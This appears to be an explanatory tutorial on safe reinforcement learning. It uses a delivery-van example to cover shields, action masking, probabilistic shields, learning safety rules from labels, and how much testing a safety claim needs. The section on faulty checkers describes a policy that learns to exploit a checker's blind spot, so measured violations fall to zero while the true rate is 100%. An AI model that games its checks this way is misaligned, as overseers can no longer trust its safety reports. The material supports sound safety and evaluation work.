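A shield is a monitor between the policy and the environment that stops unsafe actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires a shield to prove that an action is verified, meaning that every state it could lead to meets the safety rules and has a verified action of its own. If the first state has a verified action, the next state has one too, and so on until the end of the episode.

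For the van, this rule allows A, then B, then C, as the exact mask does. On larger problems, a shield may be stricter than the exact mask because it rejects any action it can't prove safe.

A shield with a fallback plan can also need much less computation than a mask. Suppose the dispatcher has one on-time route through 50 customers. When the policy proposes a different next stop, the program searches for an on-time way to finish the round from there. If it finds one within a second, it allows the stop and keeps the new route as its fallback. Otherwise it sends the van to the next stop on the old route. The van is always on time, and the program runs at most 50 searches per route instead of the 1,275 tests that a full mask needs. Some of the robot controllers that Krasowski and colleagues review keep a fallback plan like this.

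### Masking, replacing and projecting

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking with two methods that correct an unsafe action after the policy proposes it. Replacement substitutes any verified action, while projection picks the verified action closest to the proposed one.

The experiments tested each method on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected policies still committed some after converging. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often.

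Masking worked well with discrete actions. With continuous actions, it gave mixed results on the drone, where the mask could handle only box-shaped sets centred on the middle of the full range. Projection sometimes had no solution because of small rounding errors. It also moved actions to the edge of the safe set, which often left few safe actions at the next step.

With replacement and projection, the program must also choose which action to credit with the return. Suppose the van's policy proposes C after A and the shield sends the van to B instead. The round finishes on time with a return of −7. If the program credits this return to C, B and C look equally good, and the policy never learns to stop proposing C. This does no harm until someone removes the shield. The policy then has the same problem as one trained with a mask that is later removed.

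Bista advises training the critic on the action that the program carried out. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, learning from that action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, particularly under PPO, which is designed to learn from the current policy's data. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each intervention worked best for both projection and replacement. In the van example, any penalty above zero is enough, because without it, proposing B and proposing C have the same result.

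Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* why projection in particular needs a penalty. If a car may steer at most 20 degrees, proposals of 25 and 60 degrees both become 20 and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn that 25 was closer to the limit. Penalizing the squared distance between the proposed and corrected angles makes the rewards differ. With a weight of 0.1, the penalties are 2.5 and 160.

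They also compared treating the projection as part of the environment with building it into the policy. For one common type of algorithm with random policies, the two are equivalent. For non-random policies, building it in caused some training runs to fail, but extra loss terms fixed this. With those terms, it usually matched or beat the simpler approach but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Penalties helped in most of their tests, but slightly reduced the return in a navigation task with random policies.

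### When the shield's model is uncertain

Suppose traffic sometimes makes the trip from A to B take 3 units of time instead of 2. With this delay, a van on the route A-B-C reaches B at 4 and C at 6, both on time, but gets back to the depot at 8, one unit late. A shield cannot prevent this, but it can limit the probability of a late round.

If the dispatcher accepts 10% late rounds and has seen 2 jams in 50 trips, the obvious estimate of the jam probability is 4%. Under this estimate, jams don't use up the 10% budget, so the shield lets the policy save fuel by going from A to C about 6% of the time. If the true jam probability is 10%, nearly 16% of rounds are late.

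Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use a range of probabilities and plan for the worst one. At 95% confidence, 2 jams in 50 trips are consistent with a jam probability from 0.5% to 13.7%. At 13.7%, the van would exceed the budget even if it always drove A-B-C, so the designer has to collect more data before building a shield. With 20 jams in 500 trips, the top of the range falls to about 6.1%, and the shield can allow the trip from A to C about 4% of the time.

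In three simulated environments, shields based on single estimates often missed the required safety level when data was limited. The cautious shields met it but earned less reward until they had more data. However, each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the tests.

Their method takes its data from a simulator. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no simulator. It updates the model, the shield and the policy together as the agent acts, so safety is a concern while the agent is still collecting data. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee during training depends on the accuracy of a learned critic.

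### Learning a safety rule from yes-or-no labels

Sometimes nobody can write down the safety rule, but a person can recognise an unsafe action. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) introduces SABRE, an algorithm that learns the rule from a person's labels of actions as safe or unsafe, without taking any unsafe actions. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that must not fall down the stairs.

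Suppose moving forward 10 cm is safe as long as the robot is far enough from the stairs, but the robot has to learn how far that is. Staying still is always safe, and an earlier label shows that moving forward from 80 cm is safe. The robot moves to 70 cm and stops. After the episode, the program queries an evaluator on whether moving forward again would have been safe. If so, the robot goes to 60 cm next time. When the evaluator says no at 30 cm, the robot has found the limit without crossing it.

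In general, SABRE keeps every candidate rule that fits the labels so far and takes an action only if all of them allow it. It first trains the policy to reach states where the rules disagree, since labels are most useful there. Once it has resolved enough of the disagreement, it trains on the actual reward, still taking only actions that are certain to be safe.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small task with five steps and four actions per step. In five runs of 7,000 episodes, it never took an unsafe action and ended with a return similar to that of ordinary PPO, which took many unsafe actions. SABRE needed labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

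The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate rules is exactly right. If the rules depend only on distance but the robot slides on wet floors, it could still fall. The labels must also be correct, because a single wrong "yes" at 30 cm could make the robot fall down the stairs.

SABRE also needs a policy known to be safe from the start. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object that a dead end leaves no safe action for such a policy to take. Their method tolerates some noise in the labels and assumes a cautious policy that changes the state only slowly, such as driving at low speed. It guarantees safety only with high probability.

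SABRE's labels apply to single actions, so it is a poor fit for a constraint that can only be checked at the end. The evaluator would have to recognise dead ends. If it rejected only trips that arrive late, SABRE would allow the van to go from A to C, and the van would then have no safe trip left.

### When the checker misses violations

Suppose 5% of the van's rounds are late, divided equally among the five visiting orders that run late, and the clock at A has stopped, so the checker can't detect late arrivals there. B-C-A and C-B-A are late only at A, so the checker misses 40% of the late rounds. It reports a violation rate of 3% instead of 5%, and a 3% budget appears to be met.

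Training then makes the problem worse. B-C-A burns only 4 units of fuel and never incurs a penalty, so it becomes the best order. If the policy always chooses it, the measured violation rate is zero, while the true rate is 100%. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the checker never applies it to B-C-A.

Random errors do less damage. If the checker missed each late round with 40% probability, whatever the order, the average penalty would be 0.6λ, and λ would have to exceed 5 instead of 3 to make the van punctual. A learned weight with a 3% budget would settle at a true rate of 5%, in line with Han's finding that the true rate ends up at the budget minus the checker's bias (here −2 percentage points). A designer who knew the miss rate could bring the true rate back to 3% by setting the budget to 1.8%.

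False alarms can hide the misses. If the checker also flags 2% of on-time rounds, it reports

0.6 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 4.9%

This is almost exactly the true rate, even though the checker still misses two late rounds in five.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, concludes that the damage depends less on how often the checker is wrong than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. Random errors mostly delay learning, though they can lower the final result when training time is limited. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

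### When the mask is wrong

A faulty mask can let a bad action through. If the mask uses a travel time of 1 unit from C to B instead of 2, it allows the order A-C-B, which the policy will choose because it saves fuel. A working checker at the end of the round will report the late arrivals, so the designer can find the error.

The opposite error leaves no such evidence. Suppose customer B agrees to move the deadline from 4 to 5, but nobody updates the mask. A-C-B would now be on time and save fuel, but the mask still forbids it. The van keeps driving A-B-C, and the records show only punctual rounds. Because the van never drives A-C-B, the policy gets no data that would reveal the mistake.

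*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a shield built on wrong assumptions can become too cautious and block useful behaviour. Its method checks for broken assumptions while the agent runs and repairs the shield's rules. For the van, the program could compare each actual travel time with the one in the mask. This would catch errors only on trips the van makes, so the designer should also test some forbidden routes in a simulator.

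### Calibrating the checker

To find out how many violations a checker misses, the designer needs reliable labels for some of the episodes it passed. Labeling only the flagged episodes would reveal false alarms but no misses.

Suppose the checker flags 3% of rounds, all correctly, and the dispatcher phones the customers on 200 randomly chosen rounds that it passed. If 4 of these were late, the estimated true rate is

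3% + 97% × 4/200 = 4.9%

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 4 late rounds. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 7.9%, which shows that the 3% budget isn't met, but not by how much.

The result applies only to the policy that drove those rounds. As the van's policy shifts towards B-C-A, the checker's miss rate rises from 40% to 100%, and the old calibration becomes useless. Han found that one of the scoring model's biases shifted in this way during training, so the study took its labels from responses throughout a training run, with about 200 labels for each question. A designer should also repeat the calibration on the finished policy.

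### How much testing a claim needs

Even with a perfect checker, a test run without failures only puts an upper limit on a policy's likely failure rate. If the policy fails with probability *p* in each episode, the chance of *n* independent episodes without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

| Episodes without a violation | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
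|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A van operator with 1,000 rounds a day could therefore pass a test of 3,000 rounds and still have about one late round every day. A single failure during the test raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%, and the designer would need about 4,740 rounds with only that one failure to bring it back to 0.1%. No number of rounds without a failure can bring the limit to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that in their models, too, never observing an event doesn't prove that it can't happen.

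An imperfect checker weakens the claim further. If it misses 40% of failures at random, 3,000 episodes with no detected failures support only a 0.17% upper limit on the failure rate. If it always misses late arrivals at A, a policy that drives B-C-A every time passes the whole test.

The designer also has to choose the policy before the test. Suppose 20 candidate policies each have a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. Reporting only the result of a policy that passed would make that policy look safer than it is.

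The episodes must also be independent. If the van drives 100 rounds a day for 30 days and all the rounds on a day share the same traffic, the test may amount to little more than 30 observations. Thirty days without a late round rule out only traffic that causes late rounds on more than about 10% of days. And if all 30 days were dry, the test provides no evidence about how the van will perform in snow.
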